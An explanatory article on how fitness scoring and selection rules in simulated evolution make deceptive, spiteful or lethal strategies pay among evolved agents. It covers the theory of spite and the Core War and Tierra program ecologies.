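# Relative fitness and the evolution of deceptive and lethal strategies in simulated agents

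## Fitness, competition and deception in simulated evolution

Simulated evolution breeds computer programs, virtual creatures or robot controllers by repeatedly copying them, altering the copies at random and selecting among them. Engineers use it to find designs that would be hard to work out by hand, and biologists use it to study evolution under controlled conditions. The evolving individuals, or agents, compete for limited places in the next generation, and in many experiments they also meet each other during the test that decides which of them get a place. Agents in such experiments have sometimes evolved to block, mislead or destroy their competitors. Whether they do depends a good deal on how the experimenter scores and copies them.

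Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, credit Alan Turing with first suggesting, in the 1950s, that mutation and selective reproduction might produce machines able to learn, which he thought would be too difficult for a human designer to conceive. Computer algorithms based on this idea followed soon after, and experiments on robot behaviour began in the early 1990s.

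### How an evolutionary algorithm runs

Evolution does not require DNA. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differential fitness. A computer can meet all three. It replicates a data structure by copying it in memory, introduces variation by randomly changing the copy, and creates differences in fitness by selecting which structures to copy.

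Floreano and Keller describe a maze experiment that shows the steps. The agents were small two-wheeled robots, and a simple neural network linked each robot's eight distance sensors to its wheels. Each robot's genome was a string of bits that set the strengths of the network's connections. The experimenters began with 80 random genomes, which produced aimless driving. They tested each genome by letting a robot drive with it in a looping maze, and they scored the robot with a fitness function, the rule that turns an agent's behaviour into the score by which it is selected for copying. This function gave high scores for moving efficiently. They then selected the highest-scoring genomes as parents. The usual procedure is to pair the parents' genomes, swap stretches between them and flip a few bits at random. The resulting strings form the next generation, which goes through the same test. In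 fewer than 100 generations, most of the robots drove round the maze without hitting anything.

Selection takes several forms. Truncation selection keeps the best few agents and discards the rest. Proportional selection gives every agent a chance of becoming a parent in proportion to its score. Tournament selection draws a few agents at random and copies the best of them. An experimenter can change the selection method without changing the fitness function, or the reverse, so *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) lists them as separate items that a description of such an experiment should state.

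### Why selection compares agents even when the score does not

An absolute score measures an agent's performance in units of the task, such as metres travelled or food collected. A relative score, such as a win, a rank or a share of a fixed total, compares the agent with others. Selection makes this distinction less clear because an agent's chance of reproducing usually depends on how its score compares with other agents' scores, even when the score itself is absolute.

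*The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* simulates individuals with *K* traits, each with an ideal value set by the environment. An individual's absolute score is 1 − *D*/*K*, where *D* is the number of traits that miss the ideal. At the end of each generation, however, the program divides each individual's score by the sum of all the scores to get its chance of parenting each member of the next generation. In a population of two, if one individual matches the ideal on 8 traits out of 10 and the other on 4, the better one has a chance of two thirds. If the other improves to 8, that chance drops to a half, even though the first individual has not changed.

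*Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form for asexual reproduction, a standard equation in population genetics. If type *i* makes up a proportion *p* of the population and has relative fitness *w*, and the population's mean relative fitness is *w̄*, its expected proportion in the next generation is *p* × *w*/*w̄*. Doubling every type's *w* does not change this proportion. Lowering the *w* of every other type increases it as much as raising type *i*'s own *w* would, if the resulting ratio *w*/*w̄* is the same.

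Absolute and relative fitness can be confused with absolute and relative scores. Smith and colleagues use "absolute fitness" to mean an expected number of surviving offspring, and "relative fitness" to mean a quantity proportional to an expected share of the next generation. A score is what an agent earns in the test, which the selection rule then converts into descendants.

In this kind of model, the population size is set externally. Smith and colleagues consider this a limitation because the population never shrinks, however low mean fitness falls, whereas a real species in that state would be heading for extinction. Most evolutionary algorithms share this feature by design. If the programmer fixes the population at 80, for example, copies of the highest-ranked agents will fill all 80 places even if every agent performs badly. Copying the highest-ranked agents in a population of limited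 size is relative selection, whatever kind of score determines the ranking, so any agent may benefit when its rivals fail. Under truncation selection, fewer of these failures help because only rank order matters. A rival that falls from just above the cutoff to just below it frees a place, but further harm to a rival already below the cutoff brings no benefit.

### Three ways to arrange the test

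Benefiting from a rival's failure affects evolution only if some behaviour can cause that failure. In the maze experiment, each robot ran alone and was scored on its own driving, so a mutation for ramming other robots would have gained nothing. Ray (1996), in *Coevolution*, describes this lack of interaction as a common feature of traditional genetic algorithms, in which genomes interact with the fitness function and never with each other. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) uses the term "objective" for fitness that does not depend on the fitness of other individuals. Selection is still fully relative, because the algorithm ranks the agents against each other after their runs, but no agent can raise its rank by harming another.

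Under shared evaluation, agents are scored while they act in the same environment, so they can affect one another's scores even if the scoring stays absolute. Floreano and Keller describe groups of ten sugar-cube-sized robots that foraged together by pushing tokens towards a white wall. A small token gave one unit to the robot that pushed it. A large token needed at least two robots and gave one unit to every member of the group. The scoring did not compare robots, but a robot that reached a small token first, or stood in the way, could leave another with a lower count. Robots could also help one another. When the arena held only large tokens, cooperative pushing evolved in all 20 runs. When it held both sizes, robots in groups of unrelated members (their genomes no more alike within a group than between groups) specialised in the small tokens, which gave them the same score and were easier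 to move.

In the third arrangement, agents are scored by comparison with each other. In a population of programs that play tic-tac-toe or tag, for example, each program's fitness is its record of wins against the others. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* points out that anyone who wants to evolve an expert player by testing it against an expert must already have one, and that competition among the evolving players removes this need. If the opponents that determine an agent's fitness are evolving too, the process is coevolution. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a handbook chapter, describes coevolutionary methods as an approach to problems for which no function for evaluating candidates is present or known. Ray gives the example of Daniel Hillis, who evolved programs for sorting lists of sixteen numbers alongside the lists that tested them. The fitness of a list was the number of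 programs that could not sort it.

The distinction between absolute and relative scoring is not always sharp. Floreano and Keller describe an experiment in which a predator robot chased a prey robot. The prey's fitness was proportional to the time it avoided capture, and the predator's was inversely proportional to the time it took to catch the prey. Both scores were based on time, with no explicit comparison to the opponent. But the longer the prey escaped, the lower the predator's score, so the scores behaved like those of a contest. Checking whether one agent's score can rise without another's falling is therefore a more reliable way to tell the two kinds of scoring apart than looking at the units.

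### Evolution without a fitness function

All three arrangements have an explicit fitness function, because someone chose what to measure, even if it was only the number of wins. Lehman and colleagues compare such systems to horse breeding, where the breeder picks the fastest horses, and compare systems without an explicit fitness function to natural selection. In the second kind, digital organisms compete for artificial nutrients, for the processor time they need to copy their code, or for storage space to write it in. Organisms that last long enough to reproduce persist through their copies, and the others disappear. Researchers mostly use these systems to study evolution, because they have little direct use in engineering.

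Selection is still relative when there is no fitness function. The programs share an environment throughout their lives, and its memory is finite, so space occupied by one program's copies is unavailable to another's. A program that erased its neighbour and copied itself into the gap would need no reward for doing so, because success consists only of making more copies. In an intermediate design, an experimenter can put an entire population into one shooting game and replace each agent that takes a hit with offspring of the survivors, without awarding points for accuracy.

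### Deception, killing, selfish harm and spite

A lethal strategy is behaviour that removes a competitor from the simulation or stops it from running or reproducing. The term covers both the shooting and the erasure, and it applies regardless of how the attack affects the attacker.

In simulated evolution, deception means a signal or behaviour that selection has favoured because others respond to it in a way that benefits the sender and harms them. Unlike in ordinary speech, the term does not imply that the deceiver knows the truth. Suppose foraging robots carry lamps and approach light because lit robots have usually been standing at food. A mutant that lights up somewhere else draws its rivals away, collects more food and leaves more copies, so the habit spreads. Experiments with foraging robots between 2007 and 2011 produced similar behaviour. A robot whose faulty lamp happens to mislead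 a neighbour is not deceptive in this sense, because the neighbour's response played no part in how the fault arose. An experimenter can test whether rivals' responses explain the habit by running the evolution again with robots that cannot see the light. If the habit still spreads, something else must be favouring it.

None of this requires intention. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity, and the maze robots show that it can produce well-adapted behaviour without them. The robots were perfectly circular and could drive in either direction. The fitness function rewarded neither direction over the other, yet the best robots drove towards the side with six sensors rather than the side with two. They also settled at about half their top speed, which looks prudent because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and faster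 robots hit the walls. The robots did not reason their way to these habits; those that drove otherwise collided more and left fewer copies. A misleading light signal can spread through the same kind of selection.

"Spite" is similarly ambiguous, and *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes evolutionary spite from psychological spite. Biologists define evolutionary spite by its results. *War and peace*, in a discussion of infections, classifies social behaviour by its effect on the lifetime reproductive success of the actor and the recipient. Behaviour that harms the recipient is selfish if the actor gains and spiteful if the actor also loses.

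For simulated agents, it is more useful to distinguish selfish harm from spite by the actor's absolute score. Selfish harm hurts a rival and raises the actor's absolute score, for instance by freeing food. Spite lowers the actor's absolute score and can benefit it only relative to its rivals. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, instead count offspring that survive to adulthood, so they classify any harm as selfish if reduced competition eventually makes up for the actor's initial loss, however large.

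Whether an attack counts as spiteful or selfish can depend on how fitness is measured and on the selection rule. Suppose four foragers compete for four places in the next generation, and each would normally collect 10 units of food. Forager A gives up 1 unit's worth of foraging time to disrupt B's foraging, so A ends with 9 units, B with 2, and the other two with 10 each. By score this is spite, because A has less food than it would have had. Under proportional selection, though, A can expect 4 × 9/31 offspring, or about 1.16, instead of 1, so the attack is selfish by the measure Patel and colleagues use. B's expectation falls by 0.74, while the two bystanders, who gave up no food, gain 0.29 each, more than A's gain of 0.16. The gains and losses sum to zero, as Patel and colleagues assume they do in any population of constant size.

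If the algorithm keeps the two best foragers and copies each of them twice, A comes third and leaves no offspring, whereas in a four-way tie it would have had an even chance of leaving two. If the algorithm instead matches A against B alone and gives the winner both places, A's 9 beats B's 2, and the attack doubles A's expected offspring. Had A stolen B's food instead of spoiling it, and so finished above 10, the attack would have increased A's expected offspring under all three rules. Whether evolution favors a given kind of harm therefore depends on both the scoring and the selection rule, and for spite it also depends largely on how many bystanders share the gain.

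## When harming a rival pays: the theory of spite since 1970

In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton asked whether an animal would ever be "ready to harm itself in order to harm another more". Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) quote his question in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* and note that biologists have come to use it as an informal definition of spite. Natural selection should remove a behaviour that leaves an animal with fewer offspring. But according to Knowlton and Parker (1979), in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, Hamilton predicted that spite could evolve if animals directed it only at individuals less related to them than average. He also suggested that spite might be advantageous in very small populations, even if animals did not choose their victims. This second suggestion matters more for simulated agents, many of which cannot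 tell a relative from a stranger, and simple arithmetic is enough to examine it.

### The condition in a group of N agents

Suppose that an agent's fitness is its own score minus the mean score of the other *N* − 1 agents. If an act lowers the actor's score by *c* points and one rival's score by *h* points, the rivals' mean score falls by *h*/(*N* − 1). The actor's fitness therefore changes by *h*/(*N* − 1) − *c*, so the act increases it only if *h*/(*N* − 1) is greater than *c*.

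If the act instead takes *h* points from every rival, their mean falls by *h*. The actor then gains relative to that mean whenever *h* is greater than *c*, however large the group.

In the following examples every agent starts with 20 points, the act costs the actor 1 point, and each victim loses 3.

| Group and act | Actor's score | Rivals' mean | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents, one victim | 19 | 19.25 | −0.25 |
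| Five agents, two victims | 19 | 18.5 | +0.5 |
| Five agents, four victims | 19 | 17 | +2 |
| Two agents, one victim | 19 | 17 | +2 |
| 101 agents, one victim | 19 | 19.97 | −0.97 |

Repeating the single attack does not help. An agent that attacks its four rivals one at a time loses 4 points and lowers their mean by 3, so its lead shrinks by 1 point. To increase its lead, it must harm more than *c*/*h* of its rivals with one act, losing points only once. With these numbers that is more than a third, which means at least two rivals out of four, or 34 out of 100.

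A misleading signal can harm many rivals at once with little loss of fitness to the sender. The sender loses the same amount by lighting a lamp in the wrong place whether one rival sees it or a hundred do. So in a large group, selection can favor a misleading broadcast where it would not favor an attack that harms a single rival and lowers the attacker's own fitness, provided that enough rivals still respond to the signal. Selfish harm directly benefits the actor, so *c* is negative and selection favors it in a group of any size.

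### Hamilton's rule and harm without a chosen victim

Biologists usually state the condition for a social trait to spread as Hamilton's rule, −*C* + *RB* > 0, where *C* is how much the trait reduces the actor's reproduction, *B* is how much it increases the recipient's, and *R* is the relatedness between them. A spiteful act has a positive *C* and a negative *B*, so it can satisfy the rule only if *R* is also negative. Relatedness is measured relative to the average in a reference population, so it is negative when the recipient is less similar to the actor than a random member of that population would be.

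The choice of reference population matters a good deal. If it includes the actor, the actor's relatedness values to all *N* members, itself included, must sum to zero. The actor's relatedness to itself is 1, so its average relatedness to each of the others is −1/(*N* − 1), or −1/4 in a group of five. Putting the single attack from the table into Hamilton's rule gives −1 + (−1/4)(−3) = −0.25, which equals the change in the actor's lead.

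Patel and colleagues object to calling this spite, since by their measure harm is selfish if reduced competition leaves the attacker better off overall. Measuring relatedness against a population that includes the attacker treats this gain as though it were a benefit to relatives. If the attacker is left out, its relatedness to a randomly chosen victim is zero, so indiscriminate harm can spread only when it is selfish. They conclude that true spite requires an attacker to target less similar victims. Both methods predict that the same traits will spread.

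Biologists debated whether spite could explain the size of animal territories. In 1977 Verner suggested that an animal might hold more land than it could use because this kept others from limited resources. Rothstein replied in 1979 that such a trait would at first spread very slowly in all but the smallest populations. He also argued, without a mathematical model, that it could never be stable. Knowlton and Parker tested that claim using the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that, once common, does better than any rare mutant strategy. They found that indiscriminate spite can be evolutionarily stable, but its magnitude is small in large populations.

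Patel and colleagues reworked the territory model and recovered its original equilibrium. In the model, claiming more land reduces the claimant's own fertility, takes resources from its neighbours, and leaves fewer offspring competing for territories in the next generation. The stable value of the trait is 1/(*aN*), where *a* is the rate at which extra land reduces the claimant's fertility and *N* is the total population, so a population ten times larger has a tenth of the stable value. They add, as Hamilton had recognised, that very small populations tend to die out, so naturalists are unlikely to see the most extreme cases. This limit does not apply to simulations with a fixed population, which cannot die out.

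The standard definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy assumes an infinite population whose members meet in pairs. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended it to finite populations and to contests with any number of participants. He found that in a finite population, a player using a stable strategy acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors' payoffs, and that it does more to lower theirs as the population shrinks.

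In a population of five, a lone mutant is one of only four possible opponents for each of the others. If it harms whomever it meets, it lowers their average payoff noticeably. In a population of a thousand, it is one of 999 possible opponents, so its attacks barely change the others' average payoff, but each attack still reduces its own payoff by just as much.

### When the opponent is also the competitor

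This dilution is complete in the replicator dynamic, the standard model of evolution in an infinite population. A type grows in proportion to the gap between its average payoff and the population's. A rare spiteful mutant can harm only an infinitesimal fraction of the population, so it lowers its own payoff without changing the population's average. Morgan and Steiglitz state that the standard dynamic rules out the evolution of spite. The main limit on the theory is that harm that lowers the actor's own payoff can evolve only where selection does not simply compare each type with the whole population.

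They then show that a small departure is enough. Their model keeps the population infinite but changes how one type replaces another. Two individuals meet and play a game, and the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's type, with a probability proportional to the difference between their payoffs. An individual's success therefore depends on getting a higher payoff than its opponent.

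Let *G* be the game's payoff matrix, in which the entry *g*<sub>ij</sub> is what type *i* receives when it meets type *j*. The transpose, *G*ᵀ, swaps the rows and columns, so the same position holds what *j* receives. When only the difference between the two payoffs matters, the matrix *G* − *G*ᵀ determines how the population evolves. Intermediate cases use *G* − β*G*ᵀ, with β between 0 and 1. Karev (2024) uses this notation in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* and describes β as the degree of spite; Morgan and Steiglitz write it as α. At β = 0, an opponent's payoff is irrelevant. At β = 0.25, taking four points from an opponent is worth as much as gaining one, and at β = 1, a point taken is worth a point gained.

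Morgan and Steiglitz apply this to the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model of fighting over a resource worth *V*. Two Doves share the resource, and a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove. Two Hawks fight at a cost *C*, and each receives (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. If *C* is greater than *V*, the standard dynamic settles at a proportion *V*/*C* of Hawks. When β is above zero, the proportion becomes (*V*/*C*) × (1 + β)/(1 − β), which rises with β until it reaches 1 and the Doves disappear.

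In simulations with 1,000 individuals, *V* = 0.4 and *C* = 0.6, the number of Hawks settled at 667 with β = 0, at 815 with β = 0.1, and at 1,000 with β = 0.2 or 0.4. The turning point is β = 0.2 because, under the payoff matrix, Hawk and Dove then do equally well against a Hawk. Two Hawks each receive −0.1, which gives each a value of −0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.08. A Dove facing a Hawk receives nothing while its opponent takes 0.4, which gives the Dove 0 − 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.08. Above β = 0.2, being a Hawk is better even against another Hawk.

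This is spite only if the Hawks give up payoff. Take *V* = 1, *C* = 2 and β = 1. Under the standard dynamic, the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves. Once Hawks make up 80 percent of the population, a Hawk averages −0.2 and a Dove 0.1, so an individual would earn more as a Dove. Hawks still keep spreading, because a Hawk that meets a Dove wins by 1 to 0 and can replace it, while a meeting between two Hawks leaves their numbers unchanged. Once the Doves are gone, every individual averages −0.5, whereas a population of Doves would have averaged 0.5.

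Morgan and Steiglitz expect β to be small in nature, because an animal's success also depends on how it compares with the rest of the population. For small β, the proportion of Hawks rises only slightly, to about (*V*/*C*)(1 + 2β). But a programmer can easily create the extreme case by replacing the loser of each match with a copy of the winner.

Karev also asks which degree of spite would win if populations with different values of β competed. Selection favours β = 0 in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where two defectors each receive 1, but β = 1 in a version where they each receive −2. These results are weak evidence about spite, because defection takes over in both versions and two defectors then receive their original payoff multiplied by 1 − β. A high β therefore shrinks a gain in the first game and a loss in the second. Adding the same constant to every payoff can reverse the result,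 even though it would not affect competition within any one population.

### The scale of competition

Competition is most local when the winner of a contest takes the loser's place. Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, showed that local competition in general favours spite. Spite could evolve under less restrictive conditions than biologists had assumed, and Gardner and West found that earlier models that produced it had often relied on an unstated assumption of local competition.

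A model that C. Hilbe published in 2011 gives the exact relation between spite and group size. As Karev describes it, the population is infinite, but individuals interact and reproduce in random groups of *N*. The result is the ordinary replicator dynamic with *G* replaced by (1 − 1/*N*)*G* − (1/*N*)*G*ᵀ. Dividing this matrix by 1 − 1/*N* changes only the speed of evolution, and gives *G* − *G*ᵀ/(*N* − 1). The degree of spite is therefore 1/(*N* − 1), which is 1 for pairs, 1/4 for groups of five (the weight of a rival's loss in the five-agent example), and close to zero for large groups.

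So the *N* in the condition is the number of agents competing for the same places, which may be far smaller than the population. If a million agents reproduce in groups of five, a rival's loss helps an agent as much as it would in a population of five. But this holds only if the agents that can harm each other are also the ones that compete. If a program tests a million agents in arenas of five and then compares all million scores, the victim is only one of the attacker's 999,999 competitors, so spoiling its test barely helps the attacker.

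Experiments on bacteria give the theory some support. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, varied the scale of competition and the relatedness of neighbouring bacteria. Spiteful genotypes did better under local than global competition, and better at intermediate than high relatedness. This agrees with the theory, which Inglis and colleagues summarise as predicting the most spite where competition is local and spiteful genes have an intermediate local frequency. Spite is favoured less when the gene is locally common because there are few non-carriers to harm, and less when it is rare because most of the bystanders who benefit are non-carriers.

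Beyond cases like this, there is little evidence of spite in nature. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes examples of evolutionary spite as extraordinarily rare, partly because it is hard to prove that an apparently spiteful animal gains nothing later. Researchers who experiment with robots have an easier task because they can set relatedness exactly.

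### Ranks and cut-offs

The calculations so far assume that every point of lead is worth the same. But when an algorithm selects by rank or copies only a top fraction, harming others helps the actor only if it moves the actor past a rival or the cut-off.

Suppose an algorithm copies the best 20 of 100 agents. The agents in 20th, 21st and 22nd place have 51, 50 and 47 points. The agent in 21st place attacks the one above it, again giving up 1 point to remove 3 from its victim. It finishes on 49 and its victim on 48, so it takes the last place among the parents. The same attack would have reduced its lead over the mean of its 99 rivals by about 0.97. Population size does not affect whether the attack wins the agent a place among the parents. The attacker needs a rival less than *h* − *c* points ahead, and the agents behind it must be more than *c* points away.

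The attack does not help most other agents in this population, and it may set them back. The leader is already above the cut-off, and an agent in 60th place cannot reach it by harming one neighbour. In a tightly bunched population, the attacker may fall behind the bystanders, as forager A did when the algorithm kept only the best two of four.

An inherited habit of attacking, however, has to succeed on average over many tests in which luck changes the agents' ranks. Suppose the agents are equally able and luck affects their scores much more than the attacker's loss of *c* points or the victim's loss of *h* points. Each point lost then lowers an agent's chance of selection by the same small amount, and the other agents share the lost chance equally. The attacker loses *c* times this amount and gains *h*/(*N* − 1) times it, so the attack is favoured if *h*/(*N* − 1) exceeds *c*, as before.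 Rank and top-fraction selection therefore favour spite in large populations mainly when scores are predictable enough for the attack to fall on a rival just ahead.

### Strategies that no opponent can outscore

Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, call a strategy insuperable if it guarantees that an opponent never finishes with a higher payoff than the player using it. An insuperable strategy can be quite different from a Nash equilibrium strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its own payoff by changing strategy alone. They prove that at least one player in any two-player game has an insuperable strategy, and that both players have one if the game is symmetric.

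One of their examples has two strategies. Two players who both choose strategy 2 receive 8 each, and two who both choose strategy 1 receive 2 each. When they choose differently, the player using strategy 1 receives 5 and the other receives 4. Strategy 2 gives a player more whatever the opponent does. Yet strategy 1 is insuperable, because its user either ties or wins by 5 to 4.

Switching to strategy 1 against an opponent who uses strategy 2 lowers a player's payoff by 3 points and the opponent's by 4. By the condition for a single attack, the switch should be advantageous in a population of two, because 4 is greater than 3, but not in a population of three, because half of 4 is less than 3. Chalub and Souza's full model gives the same result. It uses the Moran process, in which one randomly chosen individual dies at each step and another reproduces with a probability proportional to its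 payoff. In a population with one player of each type, strategy 1 takes over with a probability of 5/9, compared with 1/2 if neither had an advantage. With three players, strategy 1 earns less than strategy 2 whenever both are present.

The general theorem covers symmetric games with two strategies. One strategy earns a higher payoff whatever the opponent plays, and the other, called insuperable, earns more than its opponent when the two strategies meet. The population has a constant size, everyone plays everyone else once, and average payoff determines reproduction in a Moran process. Under these assumptions there are two critical population sizes. Below the smaller one, the insuperable strategy is more likely to take over than it would be by chance, from any starting proportion, and above the larger one it is less likely to.

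In the Hawk–Dove game, too, population size can determine whether selection favours aggression. Chalub and Souza set the resource at 3 and the cost of fighting at 10, and gave payoffs only a weak influence on reproduction. A single Hawk was more likely than a neutral mutant to take over in populations of up to 13, and less likely in larger ones. The threshold of 13 is specific to these values. They caution that there is little evidence on how aggression relates to population size in real animals, and that members of small populations are often close relatives, which may work against the effect.

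Population size matters differently when one act affects everybody. In Chalub and Souza's public goods game, each player may put one unit into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by *r* and shared equally among all *N* players, including those who contributed nothing. With four players and *r* = 6, each contribution returns 1.5 units to every player. A player who withholds a unit therefore loses 0.5 and reduces each other player's return by 1.5. Non-contributors still finish 1 unit ahead of contributors, and Chalub and Souza expect evolution to favour them at any value of *r*. With ten players, withholding becomes profitable because the contributor's own share of the return is only 0.6. A larger population therefore changes the behaviour from spite to selfish harm rather than removing it.

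Another of their simulations produces costly harm even in a large population. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects an offer of 5 out of 20 gives up 5 and deprives the proposer of 15. Chalub and Souza began with 42,000 individuals, each with a fixed offer and a minimum acceptable offer. At every step two individuals played, and the one with the higher payoff replaced the other. Individuals who made generous offers disappeared first, followed by those who accepted low ones. All the survivors offered at most 10 and demanded at least 10. The strategy of rejecting low offers survived in this large population because replacement depended on comparing payoffs with one opponent at a time, as in Morgan and Steiglitz's model.

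### Does spite always decline as populations grow?

Finite population size is only one proposed cause of spite. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) lists others, including changing social networks, indirect reciprocity, and a tendency to meet unlike individuals more often than by chance. In the paper's model, two players repeatedly negotiate over a renewable resource. When the resource grows slowly, spiteful refusals dominate while it is depleted. Since nobody harvests after a refusal, the resource recovers, and fairer agreements follow. A refusal that harms both players in one round may therefore benefit them in later rounds, and such delayed benefits make spite hard to identify in animals.

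In a related model, the effect of population size can reverse. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, used an ultimatum game in which each player takes both roles and divides a sum of 1. Offers and demands are either 0.1 or 0.5, and a player that offers 0.1 and demands 0.5 counts as spiteful. Some players are also prejudiced and adjust their offers and demands by an amount *e*, in favour of other prejudiced players and against everyone else. Selection followed a Moran process with occasional mutations, in populations of 10, 20 and 100.

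As the population grew, spiteful strategies became less common with *e* = 0.15 but more common with *e* = 0.25, where they made up about half of the population of 100 under strong selection. When selection was very weak, their frequency stayed near a quarter whatever the prejudice, as expected by chance, since two of the eight available strategies were spiteful. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty argue that spite increased with population size because mutation and luck have more effect in small populations, where new strategies keep displacing the dominant one.

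They also simulated a slower process, in which each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next appears. At the higher level of prejudice, spite again increased with population size under moderate selection. But when they made selection a hundred times stronger, the population of 100 had less spite than the populations of 10 and 20. Whether spite declines in larger populations therefore depends on at least the strength of selection and whether agents treat their own kind differently.

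The higher level of prejudice allowed spiteful strategies to persist even in an infinite population. This seems to contradict the standard result, but the payoffs explain it. Two prejudiced, spiteful players raise their offers to each other to 0.1 + *e* and lower their demands to 0.5 − *e*. At *e* = 0.15 they offer 0.25 and demand 0.35, so both deals fail and both players receive nothing. At *e* = 0.25 they offer 0.35 and demand only 0.25, so both deals succeed and each player receives 1 in total. Above *e* = 0.2, these players lose payoffs to refused deals only when they meet other types, which happens less often as their own type spreads.

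## Programs that kill and exploit other programs, from Core War in 1984 to language-model evolution in 2026

Programs that share a computer's memory can harm one another in ways that foraging robots cannot. One program can overwrite another's instructions, use them to copy itself, or take over the processor that runs them. Which of these behaviours evolves depends on what the simulated computer permits and what selection rewards.

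### Core War

Core War is a game played between programs. D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney of the University of Western Ontario published guidelines for it in 1984, and hobbyists still write programs for it, which they call warriors. A warrior runs in a simulated memory, usually of 8,000 cells, each of which holds one instruction. The cells form a ring, so the last one is next to the first. The simulator loads the warriors at random positions, gives them no information about where their opponents are, and executes one instruction from each in turn.

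Core War's memory does not distinguish between code and data. A warrior can write to any cell, including one that holds part of an opponent, and the opponent may then execute the new instruction. Each warrior runs as one or more processes, or threads, and an instruction called DAT ends any process that tries to execute it. A warrior therefore kills an opponent by placing instructions such as DAT where the opponent's processes will reach them, and the last warrior running wins.

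An early warrior called Dwarf had only four instructions. It wrote a zero, which the original game treated as a DAT, into every fifth cell around the ring. Since the ring had 8,000 cells, a multiple of five, the zeros never landed on Dwarf's own four cells. Any stationary opponent with more than four instructions would eventually be hit. When two Dwarfs fought, each won 30 percent of the time, and 40 percent of fights were draws.

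Imp was even shorter, with a single instruction that copied itself into the next cell, which the simulator then executed, so Imp moved steadily through memory. When Imp overwrote Dwarf, Dwarf's process usually kept running as a second Imp, because its loop jumped back to a cell that now held Imp's instruction. Under the rules this was a draw, since both processes were still running, although none of Dwarf's code was still in use.

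Killing in Core War needs no evolutionary explanation, because people wrote the attacks and the rules reward killing with victory. Darwin, an older game from Bell Laboratories, shows that survival alone can count for little when the score is relative. The winner was the player with the most programs when time ran out. The game's inventor, M. Douglas McIlroy, wrote a program that opponents could not kill, but it won only a few games, apparently because it was not aggressive enough.

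Programmers have also tried to evolve warriors. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) cite attempts going back to 1991 and note that most worked only in small memories. One difficulty is that a random change to a warrior usually breaks it. Redcode, the language of Core War, has few basic instructions, but combining them with different addressing modes and numbers gives about 10<sup>11</sup> distinct instructions.

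### Tierra

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a system Ray created in about 1991. He designed its language with only 32 instructions so that more mutations would leave a working program. Tierra has no fitness function, and each program has to make its own copies. Ray objected to simulations that copy genomes according to criteria chosen in advance, because he thought such selection could never be as creative as natural selection.

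Ray also wanted to prevent programs from destroying each other as soon as they come into contact, as happens in Core War. Tierra's operating system therefore lets each program write only in its own block of memory and in a second block reserved for its offspring. Other programs can read and even execute the code in those blocks, but they cannot change it, so an attack like Dwarf's is impossible.

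Each run began with one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, in a memory with room for about 60,000. The ancestor finds its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of that length, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy as an independent program. Ray had written the ancestor to debug the simulator, and it could only copy itself. Mutations came from random changes to memory, copying errors, and instructions that occasionally gave slightly wrong results.

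After the system had executed about 400,000 instructions, some 375 programs and their unfinished offspring filled 80 percent of the memory. The operating system then began removing programs with a routine that Ray calls the reaper. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper frees the memory of the program at the top. An error can move a program one place up the queue, while successfully executing either of two difficult instructions can move it one place down. Badly flawed programs therefore tend to die early, although the risk of death generally rises with age.

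The reaper deletes programs, and no program can delete a rival directly. But each birth takes up memory and brings the next deletion closer, so a program that reproduces faster than its neighbours shortens their lives without attacking them.

### Parasites and the programs that captured them

The ancestor's descendants evolved other ways of affecting rivals. The table gives the length of one example of each type Ray describes and separates the types that kill from those that only exploit.

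| Type | Instructions | Effect on other programs | Kills or exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Competes for memory and processor time | Neither |
| Parasite | 45 | Uses a host's copying routine | Exploits |
| Resistant host | 79 | Resists the 45-instruction parasite | Neither |
| Parasite that overcomes resistance | 51 | Reproduces among resistant hosts | Exploits |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Makes a parasite's processor copy the hyper-parasite | Kills |
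| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Exchanges help with similar neighbours | Neither, among themselves |
| Cheater | 27 | Intercepts execution passing between social programs | Exploits |

One changed bit can produce a parasite. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100, and the mutation changes this to 1110, the pattern that marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. But a Tierran program locates a routine by searching the surrounding memory for a matching pattern, and the search, which Ray usually limited to 200 to 400 instructions, can extend into other programs' blocks. If a host is within range, the offspring finds the host's copying routine and uses it to copy itself.

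The parasite runs the host's code on its own processor, so the host loses no processor time and its code stays intact. Ray writes that parasites cause hosts "no direct harm, except as competitors". When selection favours small programs, parasites compete well because they have less code to copy. As parasites multiply, hosts become scarce and more parasites fail to find a copying routine. The resulting errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. With mutation turned off, host and parasite numbers rose and fell like those of predators and prey.

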